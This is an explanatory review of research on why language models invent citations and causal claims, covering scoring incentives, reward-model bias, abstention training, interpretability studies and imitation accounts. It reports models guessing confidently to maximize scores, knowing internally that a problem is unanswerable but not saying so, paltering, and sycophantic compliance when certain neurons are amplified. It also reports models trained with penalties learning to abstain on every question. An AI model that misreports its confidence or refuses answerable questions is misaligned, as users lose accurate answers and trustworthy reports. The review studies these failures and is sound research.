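If scoring is the problem, a method that reduces errors should look bad under ordinary scoring and good under a penalty. Kalai and colleagues tested this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (A copy of the instructions for the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5, so it is unclear which of the two they used.)

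The method was a simple consistency check. A model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The researchers ran the test first with no mention of scoring, then with a prompt that stated the scoring rule as credit for abstaining. Each cell in the table gives the result without the check and then with it. The error rates are calculated from the published scores.

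| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Errors, no rule stated | Score when told to guess | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

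The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. Most of the remaining errors were ones that a model made both times.

With a penalty of 1, the check improved every score, even when the researchers applied the penalty afterwards without telling the models. In that case, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The check therefore helped mainly because there was a penalty, whether or not the models knew about it. Telling the models about the penalty also made them more careful on their own. Without the check, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when it didn't know about the penalty and 0.22 when it did.

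The small gains in the "told to guess" column are less relevant. Abstaining is pointless when errors aren't penalized, so the researchers replaced the check by having the model pick the better of its two answers. The column shows that a second attempt helps a little, but it doesn't show that the original check has no downside.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. A program that always wrote "I don't know" would have beaten them. If c is the share of questions a model gets right and e the share it gets wrong, its score is c − Le, which is negative exactly when

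c/(c + e) < L/(1 + L)

At a penalty of 3, the stated rule made answering worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 75%, but fewer than 75% of the answers each model chose to give were right. At a penalty of 9, the threshold was 90%, and fewer than 90% were right.

With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose, but not enough. The scores are compatible with two interpretations. Training may have made answering such a strong habit that an instruction could only partly override it, which would support the explanation from rewards. Or the models may have applied the rule but overestimated their chances of being right, in which case the fault lies in how they judge their own accuracy.

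### Human ratings and example answers

The habit may come from reinforcement learning from human feedback as well as from test scores. In this kind of training, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike expressions of doubt, the chatbot will learn to leave them out.

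*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a bias against hedging in a reward model, which gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human ratings used to train such models showed a similar bias, but no preference for emphatic answers. Fabricated references are usually plain statements, so they can benefit from the bias against hedging without sounding emphatic.

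*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes a test that used versions of the same answer with different confidence scores attached. Reward models favored the version with the higher score, whether raters had preferred or rejected the answer.

The bias has persisted in newer reward models. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), a good reward model should rank answers in this order: direct and correct, hedged and correct, hedged and wrong, direct and wrong. All the reward models in the study preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the correct answer also fell by an average of 22.6% when it was hedged. The researchers reduced the bias considerably by adjusting the reward models, so it isn't an unavoidable result of using human preferences.

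*The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that this kind of training teaches models to produce whatever looks like knowledge. That claim is too broad, because training on human feedback has also reduced some false statements, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint. One likely reason it reduced these errors is that raters can recognize a familiar myth but not a false page number.

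Example answers may encourage guessing even without rewards. A model trained to imitate answers containing facts it never learned in pretraining may learn to give a specific answer whether or not it has the information. Gekhman and colleagues studied this kind of training in 2024 and, according to a summary by Kalai and colleagues, found that training on new information at first reduced hallucinations but later increased them. This cause would be separate from test scoring, so changing the leaderboards would not remove it.

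### Reinforcement learning and abstention

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers control the reward. Many developers now train models on mathematics and programming problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which is also how most leaderboards score answers.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models in this way on about 40,000 competition problems. They then gave the models unanswerable questions, including mathematics problems with a necessary detail removed. One problem concerned a set of consecutive numbers with one erased, but no longer stated where the set began. A trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

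The prompts invited the models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but after training they rarely did. Each of the four models was tested on three sets of unanswerable questions, and in nine of these twelve tests the model declined 2% of the questions or fewer. All four had declined more often before training, and Shi and colleagues report that the drop could exceed 80%.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for declining them. The three larger models now declined between 70% and 99% of the unanswerable test questions, while their accuracy on ordinary mathematics usually fell by five percentage points or less. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still declined very few of the mathematics problems.

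The improvement extended to factual questions, even though the added problems were all mathematical. But the factual test contained only questions nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have done equally well.

The revised reward is also not quite right for references. If a question has an answer, "I don't know" still earns 0, the same as an error. A model that maximizes the reward should abstain when it assigns a higher probability to the question being unanswerable than to its own answer being right. This helps more with trick questions than with an ordinary request for the title of a dissertation, which has an answer even if the model can't supply it.

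Other models show a similar loss of caution. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. Training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models were little better than small ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can often detect internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so, which suggests that ignorance is not the whole explanation.

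The obvious remedy is to penalize errors during training, but this can make models abstain too often. In experiments described in *KARL* (2026), rewarding only correct answers improved accuracy and eliminated abstention. Giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error often had the opposite effect, and some models learned to abstain on every question.

This happens because the model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose that six of eight answers are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is −0.75, and the abstentions score well above it. Early in training, groups with no correct answer are common, and each one pushes the model towards abstaining. Once all eight answers are abstentions, they have the same reward, so the model can't learn anything from them. *Abstention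 as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about the same kind of collapse and how to repair it.

Researchers have had more success with carefully chosen rewards. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Raising or lowering that reward changed how often the models abstained.

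*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward for factual accuracy that uses retrieved documents to check each answer. Training with this reward reduced hallucinations more than the other methods in the study, and the models learned to abstain when uncertain. Training with a reward for general quality, as judged by a language model, instead raised the hallucination rate in long answers to 65.4%. The factual accuracy reward was all or nothing, like the reward that eliminated abstention in *KARL*. The two presumably affected abstention differently because an abstention fails a test of correctness but passes a check for false statements.

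Together these experiments show that rewards can cause or prevent guessing in a model whose knowledge has hardly changed. They are better evidence for the explanation than the survey of leaderboards. However, they mostly use small models and short questions with known answers, not requests for references.

### Whether test scores shape training

A leaderboard does not change a model's weights, and companies may train their models with quite different rewards from those in public tests. OpenAI acknowledges in its blog post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use scores throughout development, including to choose data, designs and training methods, and so end up selecting models that guess. This is plausible, but they do not trace any particular decision at a company to a leaderboard.

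GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though it scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy. Developers do sometimes accept a lower score in return for fewer errors. Scores may still put pressure on them, but that pressure isn't decisive. Mohsin and colleagues make the more modest claim that right-or-wrong scoring is one of four sources of hallucination, alongside mathematical limits, faulty data and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy.

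### From guessing to particular errors

The scoring argument explains why a model answers, but does little to explain which false answer it gives. The threshold for answering depends only on the probability of being right. To maximize its score, a model should give the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, and those probabilities depend on pretraining. When the model hasn't learned who wrote a paper, the most probable answer might well be a prominent researcher in the field, which would fit the names in false references. Taken literally, the argument also implies that a model should make the same best guess every time.

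Fabricated titles are a further difficulty for this explanation. Training on accuracy will often reward a guess at a year, which has a reasonable chance of being right, but the chance of inventing the exact title of a real article is tiny. If it were one in a million, a model would need about a million attempts to earn one point, so in practice training would never reward the guess. Right-or-wrong scoring does not discourage such guesses, but it can hardly be how models learn to make them. The habit more likely carries over from questions on which guessing is rewarded, or comes from raters who accept a plausible reference without checking it.

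Midwest Frontier AI's blog post *Hallucination Scoring & Old AP Test Scoring* finds merit in the explanation but objects that it doesn't seem to cover cases where a model has the right source and summarizes it incorrectly. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues answers this only in part. It points out that scoring still rewards guessing when a search fails, and accepts that search may not prevent errors about material in the prompt.

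The explanation has the same gap when applied to false causal claims. The models that overrated useless treatments, and the one that linked news to price changes, could have given scores at or near zero. They could have avoided these errors without abstaining, so a lack of credit for abstaining can't directly explain them.

A careful causal claim is usually not an abstention either. Someone who writes that coffee drinking "is associated with" a longer life has answered the question, but more cautiously than someone who writes that coffee lengthens life. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that dividing answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" leaves out such differences. Human raters' bias against hedging is more relevant here, since it could favor the stronger wording. But the studies of reward models tested expressions of uncertainty in general and did not compare causal with correlational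 claims.

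## The explanation from failed recognition of what the model knows

The explanations based on missing facts and rewards for guessing describe how training shapes a model, but not what happens inside it between a question and a false answer. Researchers who study the model's internal activity have found signs of a check on whether it can answer. On this explanation, a model declines to answer questions about unfamiliar subjects, and writes a false citation when the check fails. The check might fail because an author's name is common in the training text, even though the model has not learned what that person wrote.

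### Features and how researchers change them

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Individual numbers are hard to interpret, because each one tends to respond to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second, simpler network to rewrite the list as a sum of features, which are patterns that each stand for a recognizable concept:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

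Here x is the list of numbers, each d is the fixed pattern of one feature, each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalizes both a poor match to x and having many features active, so only a few are active at once. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, so the labels are their interpretations.

To test whether a feature affects the answer, researchers change it while the model is running. As an invented example, suppose a layer produces only two numbers, x = (3, 1), and the feature for an unfamiliar name has the pattern d = (0.6, 0.8).

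| Change | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the feature up | x + 5d | (6, 5) |
| Remove the feature | x − (x · d)d = x − 2.6d | (1.44, −1.08) |

The rest of the model then runs on the changed numbers. If turning the feature up makes the model refuse, and adding a random pattern of the same size does not, the feature probably helps cause refusals. But a very large change can produce activity that no real text would, so an effect that appears only with very large changes is weaker evidence.

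### A refusal that is on by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They approximated parts of it with 30 million features and drew graphs of how the features influenced each other and the answer. They tested these graphs by changing features in the original model.

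When the researchers gave the model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". The name is unfamiliar, but a sentence like this normally ends with a sport. When they asked in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, the model apologized and wrote that it could find no definitive record of such a person.

In the graph for the apology, features related to sports pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that respond to any chat question activate this group, which suggests that refusal is the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group's activation. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features related to Jordan activated features for known names and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

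Changing the features had roughly the expected effects. When the researchers turned up the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport (chess, in at least one case). When they turned those features down in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical".

### The paper Karpathy did not write

Lindsey's team also asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in the same field. The citation is corrupted rather than fabricated, because the paper exists but Karpathy did not write it. When the team asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

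| Question | Did known-answer features hold back the refusal? | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Yes | Correct |
| Michael Batkin's sport | No | Declined |
| A paper by Josh Batson | No, they were inactive | Declined |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Yes, although they were only weakly active | False |

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to activate the known-answer features, even though the model did not know a paper to name. Once it had begun to answer, a famous paper from the right field was a reasonable guess. When the researchers turned the known-answer features down substantially, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined. When the question was about Batson, turning the known-answer features up made the model give a false answer.

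These experiments are good evidence that the known-answer features suppressed a refusal. They are weaker evidence that the features activated in error, because reducing their activity also disrupted the correct answer about Jordan. A more decisive test would compare the Karpathy question with questions about authors whose papers the model names correctly. If the features were just as weak in those cases, their activity would not show whether the model knows a title or is guessing.

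When the researchers turned up the unfamiliar-name features, this was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Many of the other effects appeared only when they changed features far beyond their normal activity, which suggests to them that they found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to publish successes. The Karpathy case therefore shows how a false citation can arise, but not how many arise this way.

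### Recognizing a name

Experiments on open models provide broader evidence for a recognition mechanism. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature they calculated

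separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

To find features for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They then picked the features that worked best across all four kinds of name. The best feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". Features for unknown names were also more active for songs released after the models' training data ended.

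The researchers then asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown names. When they turned up the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost every question. When they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer activate the feature, refusals fell sharply. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player. Effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

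Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained model, which had not yet been trained to decline. Post-training therefore seems to have connected refusals to an existing recognition mechanism. The unknown-name feature also weakened the parts of the model that draw on an earlier name to extract facts about it. However, as in the Anthropic study, the researchers made large changes, adding patterns about twice the size of the activity they were changing.

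Not every model uses such a signal to decline. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of how well models recognize names, found one group of models that often declined to answer about little-known people and another that never declined and always produced a confident biography. Models in the second group may lack the recognition signal, or they may have it without a strong connection to refusal.

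### When the name is familiar but the answer is wrong

Checking whether a name is familiar cannot by itself prevent errors like the Karpathy citation. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) examined such errors by measuring how much an answer depends on the name in the question. They blocked the later parts of the model from reading the name and recorded how much the predicted answer changed.

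One of their examples is the false statement that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The training text often mentions Obama and Chicago together, so his name makes the model more likely to give the wrong city. A false birthplace for an obscure person is more likely to be a guess that hardly depends on the name.

The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

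| | Errors that depend strongly on the name | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| AUROC of existing detection methods | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Share declined after training to decline them | 33% | 82% |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. If so, the Karpathy error may have passed a check that was working normally. Such a check would respond to strong associations, and the training text does associate Karpathy with the famous deep learning paper.

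Name-driven errors resemble correct answers partly because the researchers counted an error as name-driven only if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. They acknowledge this, but point out that the two groups also resembled each other in parts of the model that this definition did not involve.

Name-driven errors were also a minority of the errors, even for the most popular subjects, where they made up 14% of all answers and other errors made up 34%. The remaining 52% of answers were correct. Most of the errors were therefore of the kind detectors can find. The model made them anyway, perhaps because the prompts were sentences to complete, which gave it little opportunity to decline.

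### Neurons that predict false answers

Other researchers look for individual neurons, the basic units of the model's layers, instead of features. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked six models general-knowledge questions ten times each. They kept questions that a model answered correctly every time or wrongly every time, and measured how much each neuron contributed to the answer:

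contribution = size of the neuron's output ÷ size of the whole layer's output

Gao and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict false answers from these contributions, with a penalty that forced them to ignore most neurons. Fewer than 0.1% of the neurons remained, which the researchers call H-Neurons. On new questions of the same type, half with true answers and half with false ones, the classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers built from the same number of random neurons. The H-Neurons also helped to predict errors in biomedicine. On questions about things that do not exist, accuracy ranged from 97% for Llama 3.3 70B to 43%, worse than chance, for Llama 3.1 8B.

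The researchers multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3 to find out what the neurons do. At higher factors, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues therefore link the neurons to a tendency to comply with the user, and they treat guessing as one form of it. The same neurons also predicted errors in the pretrained models, and post-training changed them less than most neurons. The researchers see this as support for the mathematical argument that false statements originate in pretraining. Without these two findings, a tendency to comply would fit the explanation from rewards.

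None of these four tests measured how often a model gives false answers to ordinary factual questions, and later attempts to reduce such errors by switching the neurons off have failed. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, switched them off in three models, and the error rate changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, found that doing this reduced the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons instead reduced it to 48.2%.

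Because the drop in accuracy was statistically significant, Cavus and colleagues interpret it as confirmation that the neurons affect behavior. But if the neurons caused false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen because the researchers counted refusals as wrong. If the neurons make the model more likely to answer, switching them off could make it refuse some questions that it would have answered correctly. The published accuracy figures do not separate refusals from false answers, so they cannot show whether this happened.

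In the replication, the activity of 19 of the 22 selected neurons closely tracked that of neurons the classifier had not selected. The classifier probably selected only a few neurons from a much larger group with similar activity, which may be one reason why switching off those few had so little effect.

### Which details of a reference are wrong

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to references. The researchers had nine open models generate about 108,000 references from memory on 50 computer science topics, in lists of 5, 10 or 15. Software compared each detail with OpenAlex, a free database of publications, and a language model with web search rechecked the references that did not fully match. The table shows the range across the nine models.

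| Detail | Correct in lists of 5 | Correct in lists of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 7.7–20.4% | 3.4–13.3% |
| Title | 22.0–57.1% | 10.9–40.2% |
| Year | 26.4–51.9% | 21.5–40.6% |
| Journal or conference | 19.8–39.8% | 12.5–38.6% |
| DOI | 13.2–54.9% | 6.4–53.5% |
| Whole reference | 1.1–10.5% | 0.4–8.0% |

The models have between 8 and 32 billion parameters, so these rates do not describe the leading chatbots. The order of difficulty is more informative, with author names the least accurate detail for every model and list length. The first two references in a list were more reliable than the rest, which suggests that the models start with the works they know best.

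The low accuracy for authors is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues do not state how closely a list of authors had to match. If one missing or incorrect name made the whole list wrong, most long lists would be counted as wrong. A model that got each name right 70% of the time, independently of the others, would get a full list of five authors right only 17% of the time, which is close to the measured rates. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 was better at first authors than at co-authors, which suggests that strict matching lowers the measured accuracy.

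The figures for DOIs may be too high. If a reference had a DOI, the software first looked up the work registered under it, so a DOI belonging to an unrelated paper would match that paper's record. The software would then compare the reference's title and authors with the wrong paper. This could explain why Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate model overall, got more DOIs than titles right. The web search should have corrected some of these cases, and two experts agreed with 93% of a sample of 200 final labels.

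Chen and colleagues also report that citation style made no difference. For every detail, error rates differed by less than four percentage points across the eight styles they requested, such as APA and MLA. But the models had to put each detail into a separate field of a fixed form, so the requested style probably had little effect on what they wrote. The result is therefore weak evidence about references in ordinary text.

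### Amplifying and suppressing citation neurons

For each detail, Chen and colleagues selected the neurons that predicted errors in it, between 30 and 224 of the almost 1.8 million in Qwen2.5-32B. They then changed the activity of these neurons and had the model write new references. For each set of neurons, the table shows the accuracy of the detail they were selected for.

| Detail | No change | Activity × 4 | Switched off | Random neurons switched off |
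|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 4.7% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 27.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Journal or conference | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 38.1% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

(Titles start from a higher accuracy than in the previous table because this test used only ten topics.)

Amplifying the neurons lowered accuracy in every row. The researchers consider this their clearest evidence that the neurons cause errors, but they did not amplify random neurons for comparison. Amplifying the title neurons also reduced accuracy on author names to zero and on DOIs to 2.4%, which looks more like general damage than a specific tendency to invent titles.

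Switching the neurons off improved titles and authors by about six percentage points, barely changed DOIs and made the other two details worse. Each result comes from only about 100 references, so even the gains could easily be due to chance. The gains look larger when compared with the results for random neurons, but switching off so few random neurons did a surprising amount of harm. Vaddi and Vaddi found almost no effect when they changed random neurons in their models.

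The evidence that internal activity can predict false references is therefore much stronger than the evidence that these neurons cause them. A warning based on such activity could help users even if the cause is unknown.

### One general signal or several

Chen and colleagues trained probes to detect errors in one detail of a reference from the model's activity as it processed the finished text. In Qwen2.5-32B, the probes scored an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on the detail they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other details, where 0.5 is chance. A probe that could detect false authors was therefore almost useless for false titles. If the model had a single internal signal for false statements, the probes should have worked on other details too. Probes transferred better in a Mistral model, which suggests that the degree to which models represent these errors separately varies.

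Results for neurons also depend on how similar the tasks are. When Cavus and colleagues transferred classifiers between three sets of factual questions, AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. Vaddi and Vaddi used more varied tasks, including legal questions, moral judgments and finding flaws in computer code, and average AUROC fell from 0.78 within a task to 0.56 across tasks. They conclude that hallucination has no universal signature in neurons. But they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged tone in a financial news item. Such errors may have little to do with missing knowledge, so a detector for missing knowledge may not catch them.

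The probes may also fail to transfer because they did not learn a signal that the details share. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, a probe can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the property it is meant to detect, and the model may never use what the probe detects. For instance, a probe for false authors might learn which names are common, which would not help it detect false publication years. Training one probe on all five details would be a better test for a shared signal.

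These results are consistent with Ferrando's finding that one feature can respond to unknown players, films, cities and songs, because recognizing a name and recalling a particular fact are different tasks. A model could have a fairly general signal for familiar names and separate signals for whether it has recalled a title, a year or a list of authors.

This would help to explain why false references appear in the same lists as correct ones. The refusal that Lindsey and colleagues traced began with the first word of the reply. If a user asks for ten papers about depression, the topic is familiar and the request contains no unknown name, so the model starts a list. It would then need to check each title and author separately, and by that point the default refusal may no longer have much influence. Nobody has tested this directly. Chen's experiment could not test it because it required the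 models to provide a set number of references.

On this account, failed recognition depends partly on the other explanations. The model lacks a title because it is rare in the training data, and post-training affects how readily the model declines to answer. The recognition mechanism then determines whether the model says "I don't know" or gives a false citation.

### Whether the explanation extends to causal claims

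None of these studies of recognition or neurons tested causal claims, but the default refusal could plausibly matter when someone asks why an obscure event happened. If the event took place in a famous city, the city's name might suppress a refusal as Karpathy's did, and the model would then name a likely cause.

The closest evidence on causal judgment comes from *Causal Tongue-Tie*, which used questions whose stated evidence contradicts common knowledge, such as one describing a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such questions, probes recovered the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time in each of eight models, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

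It is less clear whether the models could use that information. In one Qwen model, changing the activity along the direction that carried it had almost no effect on the answers. When the model's whole internal state at one layer was replaced with its state from a matching question that agreed with common knowledge, 57% of 42 wrong answers became correct. Random answers would have been right half the time, but copying in a random state corrected clearly fewer.

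This failure differs from the one in the Karpathy case. Smoking and lung cancer are familiar topics, and the prompt supplied the evidence, so there was no reason for the model to decline to answer. A check for missing knowledge would not have prevented the error, because the model's answer followed what people usually write about smoking instead of the evidence in the prompt.

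## The explanation from imitation of text

People repeat each other's mistakes and often claim causes they have not established. According to this explanation, a model trained on their writing reproduces the usual wording of references and causal claims, so a statement it produces is true only if the usual wording happens to be true.

Unlike the explanation from rare facts, imitation can also explain errors about familiar subjects. The mathematical theory of rare facts assumes that the training text contains no errors. But if thousands of pages give the same mistaken cause for an event, a model that imitates them will probably repeat it, even if it was trained on a lot of text about the subject.

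### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for statements that people make without caring whether they are true. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, but a student who bluffs through an essay on a book they have not read does not, although parts of the essay may be right.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argue that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense. They call bullshit "soft" if the speaker is merely indifferent to the truth, and "hard" if the speaker also intends to mislead people about what he or she is doing, like a politician who pretends to inform voters but only wants to impress them. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit. They think whether it also produces hard bullshit depends on whether a program can have intentions.

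The three philosophers argue that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey the truth. If it does have intentions, they reflect its design, which is to produce convincing text, so it still does not intend to convey the truth. A rock has no concern for truth either, but ChatGPT produces sentences that look like factual claims. The philosophers also reject the word "hallucination", because it suggests that a model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it.

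This argument is mainly about how to describe the output. It does not predict how often models make false statements, since Hicks and his coauthors accept that a bullshitter can be right more often than chance, so a large improvement in accuracy would not refute the argument. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, an online reply, objects to applying Frankfurt's partly moral category to a statistical model.

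The claim about design is easier to dispute. Pretraining rewards only likely text, but many developers now also reward correct solutions to mathematics problems, and some researchers have rewarded claims that agree with retrieved documents. A model trained in these ways is partly designed to be accurate, whether or not it can care about accuracy.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces a "Bullshit Index" to measure models' indifference to truth, along with a test of 2,400 scenarios involving 100 AI assistants. Training on human feedback made models significantly more indifferent. Asking them to reason step by step also increased some forms of bullshit, including empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with true statements). If training can make a model more indifferent to truth, indifference is a matter of degree and does not come only from predicting text. The explanation from rewards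 accounts for part of this effect.

### Causal parrots

Language models often answer causal questions correctly. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) propose in *Causal Parrots* that models do this by reciting causal facts from their training text, not by understanding causes. A person could discover that altitude affects temperature by analyzing measurements from many cities, or could read it on Wikipedia, and language models learn it the second way. They can pick up false statements in the same way, which would explain why their causal answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

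The theory starts from a limit on what data can show. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person (r = 0.791), probably because both numbers are higher in rich countries. In a simplified version by Zečević's team, half of all countries are rich. Half of the rich countries eat a lot of chocolate and, independently, half of them have many laureates. Poor countries have neither. This gives three different probabilities:

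P(many laureates) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

P(many laureates | the country eats a lot of chocolate) = 1/2

P(many laureates | someone makes the country eat a lot of chocolate) = 1/4

The second probability is higher than the first because a country that eats a lot of chocolate must be rich. Making a country eat chocolate does not make it rich, so the third probability is the same as the first. Someone who had read that wealth explains both chocolate consumption and the number of laureates could work out the third probability, but someone with only the figures for chocolate and laureates could not, because the same figures would arise if chocolate produced laureates.

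A structural causal model is a set of equations that describes how each variable depends on its causes. Zečević and colleagues define a "meta" model as one whose variables include facts about another causal model. An encyclopedia can serve as data from such a meta model, because it states the results of other people's experiments. A language model could therefore give correct causal answers just by learning which sentences occur together.

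The researchers conjecture that language models give correct causal answers only by reciting causal facts from their training text. To prove this, they would have to trace the facts to the training text, show that reciting them minimizes the training error, and show that models do recite them. They consider the first two steps infeasible or extremely difficult. Their experiments address only the third, so the results can be consistent with the conjecture but cannot confirm it.

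One result fits the conjecture well. When asked whether a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers is heavier, GPT-3 chose the metal. But when the prompt described this as what most people say and then continued "but in reality", GPT-3 completed the sentence correctly. The new wording made the prompt look like the beginning of a correction, and the model continued it as one, even though the wording added no information about metal or feathers.

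Another result fits the explanation from imitation less well. The researchers wrote six questions about causal chains of made-up things, such as "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-3 answered none of them correctly, but GPT-4 answered all six. The researchers warn that GPT-4 may have trained on an earlier version of some of the study's other questions, but its training data is unlikely to have included anything about what a Quab causes. Even if GPT-4 relied on a general rule from that data, that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C, applying the rule to new cases seems to be reasoning rather than parroting.

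### The order in which a text mentions events

In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can infer causes that they have not read about. They trained Llama 2 models on passages about 100 invented events, which had numbers instead of names. The researchers decided which events caused which, but most of the training sets stated no causes, and some gave only the order of events in time.

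One training set always mentioned the earlier event first, as in "X preceded Y". Another always mentioned the later event first, as in "Y followed X". For each pair of events, the researchers then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the claims that X causes Y, that Y causes X, and that neither causes the other. The table shows how often the model with 7 billion parameters favored the claim that X causes Y.

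| Training text | Claim worded "X causes Y" | Claim worded "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.6% | 1.9% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The model almost always favored a claim that mentioned the events in the same order as the training text. Larger models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, also relied on the order of mention.

Joshi and colleagues describe this as inferring that the event mentioned first is the cause, but the table suggests that the model learned only the usual order of the event numbers. After reading "Y followed X", it favored "Y is caused by X", in which the event mentioned first is the effect. The results were also nearly the same when the researchers replaced the causal claims with neutral ones, such as "X is related to Y". The scoring may have encouraged this pattern, because the researchers compared only the probabilities of the last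 event number in each sentence.

The model relied less on order of mention when as few as one in ten of the training statements were in the opposite order. Real text is much more mixed than that. Joshi's team searched a large collection of training text called the Pile for 40 well-known causal relations, such as the one between smoking and cancer. When the cause and the effect appeared close together, the cause came first 60.8% of the time and the effect about 39%. Order of mention is therefore unlikely to explain many errors about well-known causes, but it may matter more for obscure events that appear in a model's training text in only one order.

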